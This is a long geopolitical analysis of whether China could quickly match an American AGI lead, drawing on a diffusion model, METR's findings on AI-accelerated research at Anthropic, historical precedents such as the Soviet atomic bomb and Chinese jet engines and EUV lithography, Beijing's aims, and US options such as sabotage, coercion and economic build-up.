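Compute could also limit how much a follower can absorb. In the model, a follower eleven times as far behind copies eleven times as much each month, but copying takes compute, both to train on the leader's outputs and to rerun its experiments. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months in both countries, so it grows eightfold by the end of the takeoff. If China's compute grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 a year, as in the more generous cases considered earlier, it would increase only three- or fourfold. Chinese labs would then have to absorb roughly three to four times as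 much per unit of compute. AI that helps with the copying might make that possible.

If there is a maximum rate at which the follower can copy the leader's advances, its lag no longer has an upper limit. Once the leader moves faster than the follower can through its own research and copying combined, the follower falls further behind every month. If the leader moves twice as fast as the follower can, the lag grows by six months every year.

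Gan's calibration probably also understates China's own research. In it, the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. If research pace scales with the square root of compute, that corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute, far less than China is estimated to have. An eleventh of the leader's compute would give 30%. When Gan sets own research at 27%, with correspondingly less diffusion, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 9.1. At 42%, close to what a fifth of the leader's compute would give, it falls to 7.6. Either Chinese labs get much less research out of their chips than the square-root rule implies, or the AI Futures Project's one-year catch-up time is too long.

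If the leader stopped, a follower that relies less on copying would catch up sooner. Its maximum lag would also be larger, because δ would be smaller, so anything that hurt its own research would increase its lag more.

The assumed length of the takeoff seems to matter less than expected. When Gan doubles it to three years and refits the model, δ barely changes, at 11.2%.

### Is AI speeding up American research?

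The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, though they give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data on model performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

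The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

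According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, the redactions slightly reduce δ.

Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for research that AI has accelerated. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers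 it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Evidence from OpenAI looks more dramatic. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity of thirteen models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, before the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year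 after that, 7.1 times as fast.

That break may have little to do with AI doing research. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. A model it finished around March 2026 then combined two years of research at once. Larger training runs on compute that OpenAI already had could explain the progress in the months that followed. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI is clearing a backlog, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone.

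METR's finding about Anthropic faces a similar objection. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, nostalgebraist compares the two labs' records on Epoch's capability index. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance for that, because coding agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the frontier's speed again after reasoning models did, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as it did before them, and it isn't. Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

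This fits METR's view that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, but is harder to reconcile with the 80% that METR attributes to AI now. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, and others can't assess it while it remains secret. AI is probably already speeding up research at the leading labs noticeably, but it is much less certain that it has doubled the pace.

If δ is 10.6%, as in Gan's calibration, a doubling of American research speed would lengthen China's lag only modestly. At that δ, a steady six-month lag means that Chinese labs' own research runs at 36% of American speed. If all American labs doubled their speed and Chinese research stayed as it was, the lag would eventually settle at 7.7 months. Even a sevenfold increase would lengthen it only to 8.9 months. If δ is half as large, a doubling would take the lag from 6 months to 12.4.

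Chinese research would also improve. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress among publicly available models in the skills that matter for AI research. Chinese labs have already used Claude as a research assistant, and they have capable models of their own.

### Capability is more than one number

Gan's equations require a single measure of capability, but whether the frontier has sped up now depends on the measure. OpenAI's log-perplexity broke from its trend in 2026, while Epoch's capability index and a similar index from METR did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they turn extra output into better answers, so a model could be much better at predicting text without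 scoring much higher on tests.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief scientist, gives the company's figures in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan calls this kind of loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. It measures the raw model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

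Advances in the two stages probably diffuse at different speeds. A Chinese lab can learn a lot about solving problems from transcripts of an American model, but it can't get a better base model that way, because the transcripts contain far too little text. If δ were 20% a month for skills learned in the later stage and 3% for the quality of the base model, the lags could be at most 5 and 33 months. At those ceilings, an index that weighted the two equally would show a lag of about 19 months. If AGI needs the better base model, the longer lag determines when China gets it. OpenAI's figures suggest that American labs made much of their recent progress on the base model.

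### Pulling away or staying close

Anthropic expects the advantage that American labs get from their compute to compound as models do more of the research on their successors. This is part of its case for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

In Gan's model, a lead that long requires a large cut in diffusion. If the leader's speed stayed constant, δ would have to fall to 8.3% a month for a 12-month lag and 4.2% for a 24-month lag, even if Chinese labs did no research of their own. If the leader's speed doubled every seven months, the figures would be about 4.3% and 1%. Acceleration makes a lead measured in months harder to keep, so Anthropic's prediction depends more on cutting off Chinese labs' access to chips and know-how than on automated research. Someone who cares about the gap in capability rather than in months can reasonably be more optimistic about how much automation would help the leader.

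Whether the leader keeps speeding up depends on how strong the feedback loop is. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether better models can do enough extra research on the next models for progress to accelerate without more compute. Suppose one point of capability lets AI do enough extra research to add another half a point, which adds a quarter, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and total two points. If each point adds more than one, progress keeps speeding up until something else stops it. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence that the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

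METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes what he describes as a naive extrapolation from this finding, that AI that can improve itself without human help could be less than a year away.

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, analyses one possible bottleneck. AI has sped up coding more than anything else, but faster coding soon stops helping if progress also needs work that AI can't yet speed up. A researcher who spends half the week writing code could at most double their research output, even if coding took no time. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling, and the limit would rise if AI also became good at choosing experiments and interpreting results.

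Whether bottlenecks help the follower depends on which resource is scarce. If it is time, because a large training run takes months no matter who designs it, bottlenecks slow both countries and keep the follower close. If it is compute for experiments, they favour the country with more chips, and an American lab and a Chinese lab with equally good automated researchers would progress at quite different speeds.

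A leader could also pull away without any runaway improvement in AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026, RAND) models two competing economies that differ in technology, hardware and how widely they use AI. Widespread use generates data that improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. Two patterns recurred across thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In one, diffusion and slow investment eroded the lead. In the other, the feedback passed a critical strength and even a modest lead grew into lasting dominance. An intelligence explosion was sufficient but not necessary for the second pattern.

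In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whoever is ahead, which leaves out this feedback. Sytsma, however, assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that companies can deploy it reliably, which makes the profits and the feedback larger. The simulations show that a permanent lead is possible under a wide range of assumptions, but not how likely it is. They also suggest that a follower's efforts to stop the leader from pulling away are much more effective while the gap is small.

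Rendall and colleagues note that espionage is the main reason to doubt that any of these leads would last. A follower that stole an automated AI researcher would close the gap at once. But with an eleventh of the leader's compute and no other diffusion, it would start to fall behind again at the same rate of about eight months a year. If it could repeat the theft every year, it would never be much more than eight months behind, unless the leader was accelerating.

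## How quickly rivals matched earlier technologies

Gan's equations depend on a diffusion rate that nobody has measured. A cruder check is to look at how long rivals took to match earlier technologies. The usual precedent for the inevitability argument is the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union had four years after the United States. Jet engines and the machines that print advanced chips fit the argument much less well, because China is still behind on both after years of spending and spying to catch up.

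### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union already had spies inside the American project and a small programme of its own. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the order that turned this programme into a crash effort. Soviet scientists exploded a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test.

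Gwern is therefore right that a success can prompt a rival to race. But seeing a bomb work didn't let the Soviet Union build one faster than the United States had. The Manhattan Project took about three years from the summer of 1942, and the Soviet crash programme took four. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Soviet scientists had planned on two and a half years, but trouble with their plutonium reactor added eighteen months.

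The Soviets had plenty of help. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave them the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which they copied for their first device. The US government published a long report on the Manhattan Project in August 1945. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records about the Soviet test, estimates that espionage saved them a year or two. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) also cites the Soviets' "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb would work.

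The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. It had to mine uranium, refine it into very pure metal, partly with the help of German specialists, and then build a reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the southern Urals, and a plant to extract the plutonium. Even after the test, production was slow. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, about as many as the United States had in 1946.

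### Why American forecasts were wrong

CIA analysts had expected the American lead to last about eight years, twice as long as it did. In October 1946 they thought that the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which the agency's director sent to President Truman in July 1948, called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. The analysts repeated mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, and again on 20 September, three weeks after it.

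The main cause was an underestimate of the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore and restricted exports of equipment for processing it, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore. But by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals, and it made do with ore that was often only 1 or 2% uranium.

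The CIA had evidence that the Soviet Union was producing uranium metal on a large scale. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium. But known Soviet uranium reserves couldn't support a programme of that size, and the analysts trusted the reserves figure over the calcium evidence.

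The forecasters also thought the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, that mistake accounts for a quarter to a half of the forecasting error.

The analysts knew their rival was short of a vital input but underestimated how well it could manage with poorer supplies. Forecasters made a similar mistake about Huawei's output in 2025 because they missed how many foreign parts the company had stockpiled. So a large measured deficit in chips is weaker evidence of a long lag than it looks.

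The Americans soon found out that they were wrong about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. On 3 September 1949, a US Air Force plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test. An AI system produces no fallout, so a rival could have AGI for some time before the US government knew.

### What the United States did with its monopoly

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international agency, provided that inspections and penalties came first. The Soviet Union refused. That same year, Congress ended atomic cooperation with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

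The United States never told the Soviet Union to stop its nuclear programme or face attack. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive strike, which Gwern thinks could have preserved the American monopoly but was never going to happen. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, and little desire to fight another war. Its government also thought it had several more years before the Soviet Union would build a bomb.

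The end of the monopoly helped to prompt NSC 68, the April 1950 report that called for a huge increase in American military spending. Burr thinks the loss of the monopoly also emboldened Stalin to back North Korea's invasion of the South.

The US monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, longer than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive, but it gave the United States no lasting control over the Soviet Union. That supports Gwern's suspicion that a government with a lead will put off the hard decisions until the lead is gone. The comparison is imperfect because AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, could spend those four years doing research, including on how to build better AGI.

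### The hydrogen bomb and later nuclear powers

How long the Soviet Union took to match the American hydrogen bomb depends heavily on what counts as a match. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a two-stage device, in which an atomic explosion compresses and ignites a separate store of fusion fuel. It released as much energy as ten million tons of TNT, but it weighed more than 70 tonnes and no aircraft could carry it. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. It was much less powerful, but a bomber could carry it. The Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage bomb until 22 November 1955, three years after the American test.

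Either interval is shorter than the one for the atomic bomb. Soviet physicists had been working on fusion weapons since the late 1940s, and by 1952 they had reactors, laboratories and a team that had already built an atomic bomb. The interval mostly reflects two programmes running in parallel. China's position in AI is closer to the Soviet position in 1952 than in August 1945, because its labs are already building frontier-scale models.

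Other countries took longer. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after the Americans. France followed in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974 and North Korea in 2006. Much of the difference comes from how much industry each country had and when its government decided to build a bomb. China started in earnest in 1955, with Soviet help that it later lost, and needed nine years. It then took 32 months to go from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, compared with more than seven years for the United States and eight and a half for France.

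### Jet engines and lithography

The turbine blades of a modern fighter engine spin in gas hotter than their melting point. Engineers can measure a foreign blade, but they can't learn from its shape how to cast and cool one that will last.

The National Interest's *The One Enormous Problem Tailing the Chinese Air Force* points out that China had Russian AL-31 engines to study when it developed its own WS-10, but still couldn't make engines as good. At one point, Chinese engines in a copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian original. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015.

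China's best stealth fighter, the J-20, is meant to have a newer engine, the WS-15, which would let it fly faster than sound for long periods without afterburners. The American F-22 has been able to do that since it entered service in 2005. A J-20 prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023, but *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the two aircraft seen at an air show rehearsal on 4 December 2026 still had the older WS-10s. It is unclear how many WS-15s are in service. A commentator on Chinese state television, quoted in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026), says the domestic engines already in use allow sustained supersonic flight. Even if that is true, China needed well over a decade to match the F-22 in this respect.

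Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography may take even longer. Only the Dutch company ASML has ever sold EUV machines commercially, and chipmakers began volume production with them in 2019. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Using ASML's history as a guide, the paper forecasts commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s.

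China has parts of the technology. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes it as three to five years from mass production. ASML needed about 250 watts to make its machines fast enough for chip factories. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China also has a prototype of a whole machine, but that it had made no chips by August. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, one analyst compared China's position with ASML's in 2004. ASML took another fifteen years to reach volume production.

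Export controls explain only some of this delay, because ASML itself needed decades to develop a commercial machine.

### Have weapons become harder to copy?

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think that cases like these reflect a general change. Their article *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) disputes the common view that followers can copy what works and skip the leader's mistakes. They argue that copying saves much time only if the know-how can spread to other countries and the follower's existing industry can use it. Both conditions held before the First World War. In 1906, Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, but it matched the Dreadnought in three to five years because its steel and chemical companies could apply their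 skills to armour and shells.

Since then, weapons have become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 on 5.6 million. Each new part can interfere with others, and engineers learn to prevent this by building and testing. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. Even the United States can lose it. When American engineers tried to remake a material for old nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, they had few records and almost none of the original staff, and needed ten years and more than $90 million.

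The Gillis' main modern case is the J-20, a Chinese stealth fighter. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China could examine an American F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. The J-20 still took about twenty years to develop, as long as the F-22, and was inferior to it when it entered service in 2017. It was also not much cheaper. The Gillis put the saving at 14 to 20%, although the prices they quote imply 16 to 30%.

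Stolen plans can also be useless without the right tools. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from Toshiba, with controllers from a Norwegian company, in breach of Western export controls. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. This weakens the Gillis' case a little, because it suggests that a follower that knows what to do but lacks one tool may catch up quickly once someone sells it that tool.

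The political scientist Robert Farley replied in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the two cases differ in more than complexity, because Dreadnought combined existing technologies while stealth was new. He also gave more weight to export controls, patents and the arms trade. If he is right about Dreadnought, an AGI that came from scaling up familiar methods would be easier to match than one that depended on a new idea. If he is right about legal barriers, policy causes part of every long lag.

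Farley also observed that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that second place may be worth little, because a stealth aircraft has to hide from the other side's latest radar and a few loose fasteners can make it visible. They added that a Soviet physicist had published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962.

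Their evidence on the J-20 is old. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* describes the current version as technologically mature and puts production at about 120 a year in late 2025, up from 20 in 2020. At that rate, China builds more stealth fighters in two years than the United States built F-22s in total. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) is more dismissive, noting that China had yet to field any rival to the B-2 stealth bomber after 27 years. The two assessments are compatible, because China has taken a long time to match the best American aircraft but can make a somewhat worse one in large numbers.

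### Where AI models and AI chips fit

The Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb in four years, even though the bomb was complicated and depended on a huge industry. One reason is that a slightly worse bomb still destroys a city, whereas a slightly worse stealth fighter may lose every fight. AGI could resemble either. A country that wants AI to run factories or do research needs only a good enough system and would lose little by being second, but a country that wants to break into networks defended by a better AI may find a slightly worse system useless.

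Tacit knowledge matters in building AI models, since labs learn from failed experiments that they never publish. But programmers and mathematicians can move into the field fairly easily. Meituan, the food-delivery company, trains large models, much as Rolls-Royce went from making cars to making reliable aircraft engines within a year during the First World War. Chipmaking, like making jet engines, is harder to enter. Running a process with hundreds of steps takes experience with particular machines, which a company can't get by hiring a few good generalists.

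A lab that trains models needs few specialised suppliers besides those that provide its chips, and it can rent the chips. A chipmaker needs lithography machines, memory, chemicals and measuring tools, each with its own suppliers. China has to replace many of these suppliers at once.

The biggest difference from these earlier technologies is that a trained model is a file. A stolen copy of its weights is the finished product, and it runs as well as the original on suitable hardware. The fifty terabytes that Chinese hackers took described aircraft that still had to be built. A chip's design is also a file, but making the chip requires a factory that China may not have.

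Rivals can also query a model and train their own models on its answers, unless its developer keeps it in-house. Soviet physicists had no comparable access to American bombs. A chip's owner can run any program on it, but learns very little from it about how the factory made it.

AI models therefore belong with the fast cases and AI chips with the slow ones. That probably explains why Chinese labs could follow OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months while Chinese chipmakers remain years behind. The best precedent for AGI then depends on how much computing AGI needs. The hydrogen bomb is a reasonable guide if a Chinese lab could train and run AGI on chips it already has, but EUV lithography is a better one if AGI needs far more chips than China can make or rent.

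AI might help rivals catch up faster in the cases that have been slow. In 2019 the Gillis judged that machine learning could only complement human creativity in engineering. That looks doubtful now that AI systems prove major mathematical conjectures. A capable AI engineer could work out some of what ASML's staff know from experience, though somebody would still have to build and test the parts.

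### Why these cases give no base rate

| Technology | First success | Rival's success | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909–11 | 3–5 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Advanced stealth fighter | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | 12 years, for a weaker aircraft |
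| EUV machines in volume production | Netherlands, 2019 | China, not yet | 7 years so far |

Averaging the last column would be misleading, as would concluding that rivals succeed within five years in three cases out of five. Writers cite these cases because they are striking examples of fast or slow imitation, and a different selection would give a different average. The intervals also depend on what counts as a match. Counting the Soviet test of August 1953 as a hydrogen bomb cuts that interval from three years to nine months, and requiring an aircraft that truly equals the F-22 lengthens the stealth interval by an unknown amount. The EUV interval is still growing because the race isn't over.

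To calculate a proper base rate, researchers would need to choose technologies without regard to how the races ended, and decide in advance which country is the rival, what counts as catching up and how much effort counts as trying. They would also need to include countries that tried and failed. By common counts, about thirty governments have explored building nuclear weapons and ten have built them. Many of the other twenty stopped by choice or under pressure, and few had resources comparable to those of the Soviet Union or modern China. Leaving them out makes success look certain, but counting them all as failures would make China's chances look far too low.

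## Whether China would try, and whether it could be stopped

Many governments that gave up on nuclear weapons did so because they decided they didn't want them or because other countries pressured them. China could fail to get AGI for the same reasons, even if its labs had the chips and the know-how. The inevitability argument therefore holds only if China would choose to build AGI and nobody would stop it.

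### What Beijing has asked for

The "AI+" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025, is the fullest recent statement of the Chinese government's aims. The term AGI doesn't appear in it. Its main targets are for the adoption rate of AI agents and smart devices, which the State Council wants above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers competing to improve efficiency, win users and put AI into cars, phones and robots. They talk less than American developers about AGI as a turning point in history. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, also thinks Beijing's priority is applying AI across the economy. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a two-sided race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading".

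State spending fits this view. In January 2025 China set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) national fund for AI companies, to be spent over several years. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 alone at $650 billion. The comparison understates China's effort, because local governments, state banks and the companies themselves add a lot more, but the national fund is too small to be a crash programme.

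Beijing has also made it harder for its own labs to get chips. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying any. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin cites remarks by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had sold none by the spring of 2026. A government that thought it was months away from losing a decisive race would probably have let its labs buy the chips.

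Some analysts instead read the same evidence as showing that Beijing regards frontier breakthroughs and wide use of AI as goals that support each other. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes the AI+ targets as linked to AGI and points to local AGI programmes that began in 2020. The link between the targets and AGI is Jamestown's interpretation, but a government can want both frontier breakthroughs and wide use.

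The two goals are hard to separate, for example in robotics. According to Brookings, the latest five-year plan makes "embodied AI" (robots, self-driving cars and similar machines) a target industry. Brookings counts this as practical application. *China's Embodied AI* (Chang, Weber and Chou, 2025) finds that China backs the technology both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI.

Translation adds to the confusion. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. So counting how often it appears in official documents proves little.

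The evidence from 2026 hasn't settled whether China would try to build AGI. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, called China's approach a "messy and still-developing mix" in an August report for CNAS. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Two months earlier, CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) took a harder line, arguing that the Party uses advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. Both can be right, since a government can use AI for all those purposes without aiming at AGI.

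### The companies already want it

Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, as exceptions to the general lack of interest. In February 2025 Wu called AGI Alibaba's primary objective, and the company promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI infrastructure over three years.

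Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, also started the company to reach AGI. He has set three milestones: models that handle very long texts, models that understand several kinds of data, and a design that keeps improving itself without human help. Zhipu says it wants to make machines think like humans. In March 2025, funds linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan in Zhipu. Some state money is therefore going to a lab with that ambition, despite what the AI+ plan leaves out.

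Statements like these are easy to make, and they help companies recruit researchers and attract investors. But the labs also act as though they mean them, training the largest models they can and releasing new ones every few months.

China could reach AGI without its leaders deciding to pursue it, which makes the premise easier to satisfy than it sounds. If they just let their companies carry on, a company could get there by improving its coding agents each year. Graylin notes that neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek had achieved before January 2025.

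Beijing's choice would matter much more if AGI needed more chips than any single Chinese company could get, because only the state could make Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei pool their hardware. It hasn't done so, and Graylin says the labs compete fiercely, far more than they coordinate.

### Would an American AGI change Beijing's mind?

China's current priorities don't reliably predict what it would do once the United States had AGI. Stalin, for example, ordered a crash atomic programme only after Hiroshima. Mateusz, who studied the question for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks an American project aimed at dominance could provoke a matching Chinese one, in which case Washington's fear of a race would have caused one. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, argues for cooperation on AI safety but accepts that "no major power wants to fall behind".

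Beijing could still have reasons to hold back. The Party wants AI it can control, and its officials already review models before public release. An AGI that its own developers struggled to control would threaten the Party as well as its rivals. Chinese leaders might also prefer to limit the technology if the first AGI, built in the United States, caused a disaster within months. They would then have a good argument for asking Washington to do the same.

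If the first AGI mostly made the United States richer and stronger, though, it is hard to imagine China not trying to build its own. Deciding late would also set China back less than it did the Soviet Union, because China already has the labs and many of the chips. Its government could lift its limits on chip imports in a day, although Washington might no longer allow the sales.

The chance that China would try to build AGI after seeing an American one work therefore looks higher than 90%. How hard it would try is less certain, and this affects how far behind the United States it would finish more than it affects whether it would eventually succeed.

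### What the United States could do with a lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Stopping a single Chinese project would take a much smaller advantage. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. But in those wars it was trying to decide who governed a country, which is harder than delaying a technical programme. The wars therefore cast more doubt on whether a much stronger country could dominate the world than on whether it could sabotage a rival's project.

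**Sabotage** is the quickest option, and an AGI might be very good at it, but its effects wear off. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium.

China could probably recover quickly too, because its supply of compute is growing fast. If its stock of chips doubles every year, it will gain as many chips in the next twelve months as it has now. Losing half of them would set it back about seven months, and losing all of them would set it back a year. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the delays would be about five and nine months. These estimates hold only if new chips keep arriving, so sabotage would delay China much longer if Washington had also cut off the supply.

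**Coercion** means telling Beijing to stop and threatening to punish it if it doesn't. If the US lead were six months, China could negotiate until the lead was gone. Even with a longer lead, compliance would be hard to check, since inspectors would have to find software and ordinary-looking data centres across a huge country. Threats to use a secret cyber weapon are especially awkward, because the attacker may have to reveal something about how the weapon works to be believed, which gives the defender a chance to block it.

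China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, which limits any US threat of force. If an AGI helped the United States destroy 95% of them in a surprise attack, about 30 would be left, and even at 99% there would be six. Fearon's objection that the attacker could never rehearse applies here as well. A president would have to risk losing several American cities on an untried plan drawn up by an AGI less than a year old.

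**A build-up** would avoid that gamble. The United States would use its lead to grow so much stronger that China could no longer compete. The table shows how much larger the American economy would become relative to China's for a given lead, assuming AGI sped up American growth from the first day.

| Extra American growth a year | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
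| 30% | 14% | 30% | 69% |
| 100% | 41% | 100% | 300% |

Once China also had AGI and grew at the same rate, the ratio would stop rising but wouldn't fall back. A one-year lead with 30% extra growth would leave the United States permanently 30% richer relative to China. That is a large gain, but the American economy is already about one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates, and the United States still can't dictate to China. Only the bottom right of the table looks like a decisive advantage, and growth of 100% a year would be unprecedented.

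Military power would probably grow more slowly at first, because weapons have to be built. Even with extraordinary effort, the United States took two years to increase its annual production of military aircraft eightfold, from about 6,000 in 1940 to 48,000 in 1942. Automated factories might increase production faster, but China starts with more of them. According to Graylin, it accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why people who expect a small lead in models to bring military domination pay so little attention to manufacturing, energy and logistics.

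Even software takes time to reach the military. Graylin says that the US military can take more than a year to approve a model for classified work, and cites reports that planners of the recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old version of Claude. If Chinese labs trail by six to nine months, that version was roughly a year behind the best Chinese models. An emergency would surely speed up approvals, but a six-month lead in the lab may still give the military no lead unless it changes how it adopts new models.

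Cyberattack is the main exception, since finding flaws in software doesn't require manufacturing anything. An American AGI could probably do more damage to Chinese networks in its first month than any new weapon could do in two years. It could also find and fix flaws in American networks, which would make retaliation less frightening. If six months of AGI gave the United States any usable advantage over China, it would probably be in cyber operations.

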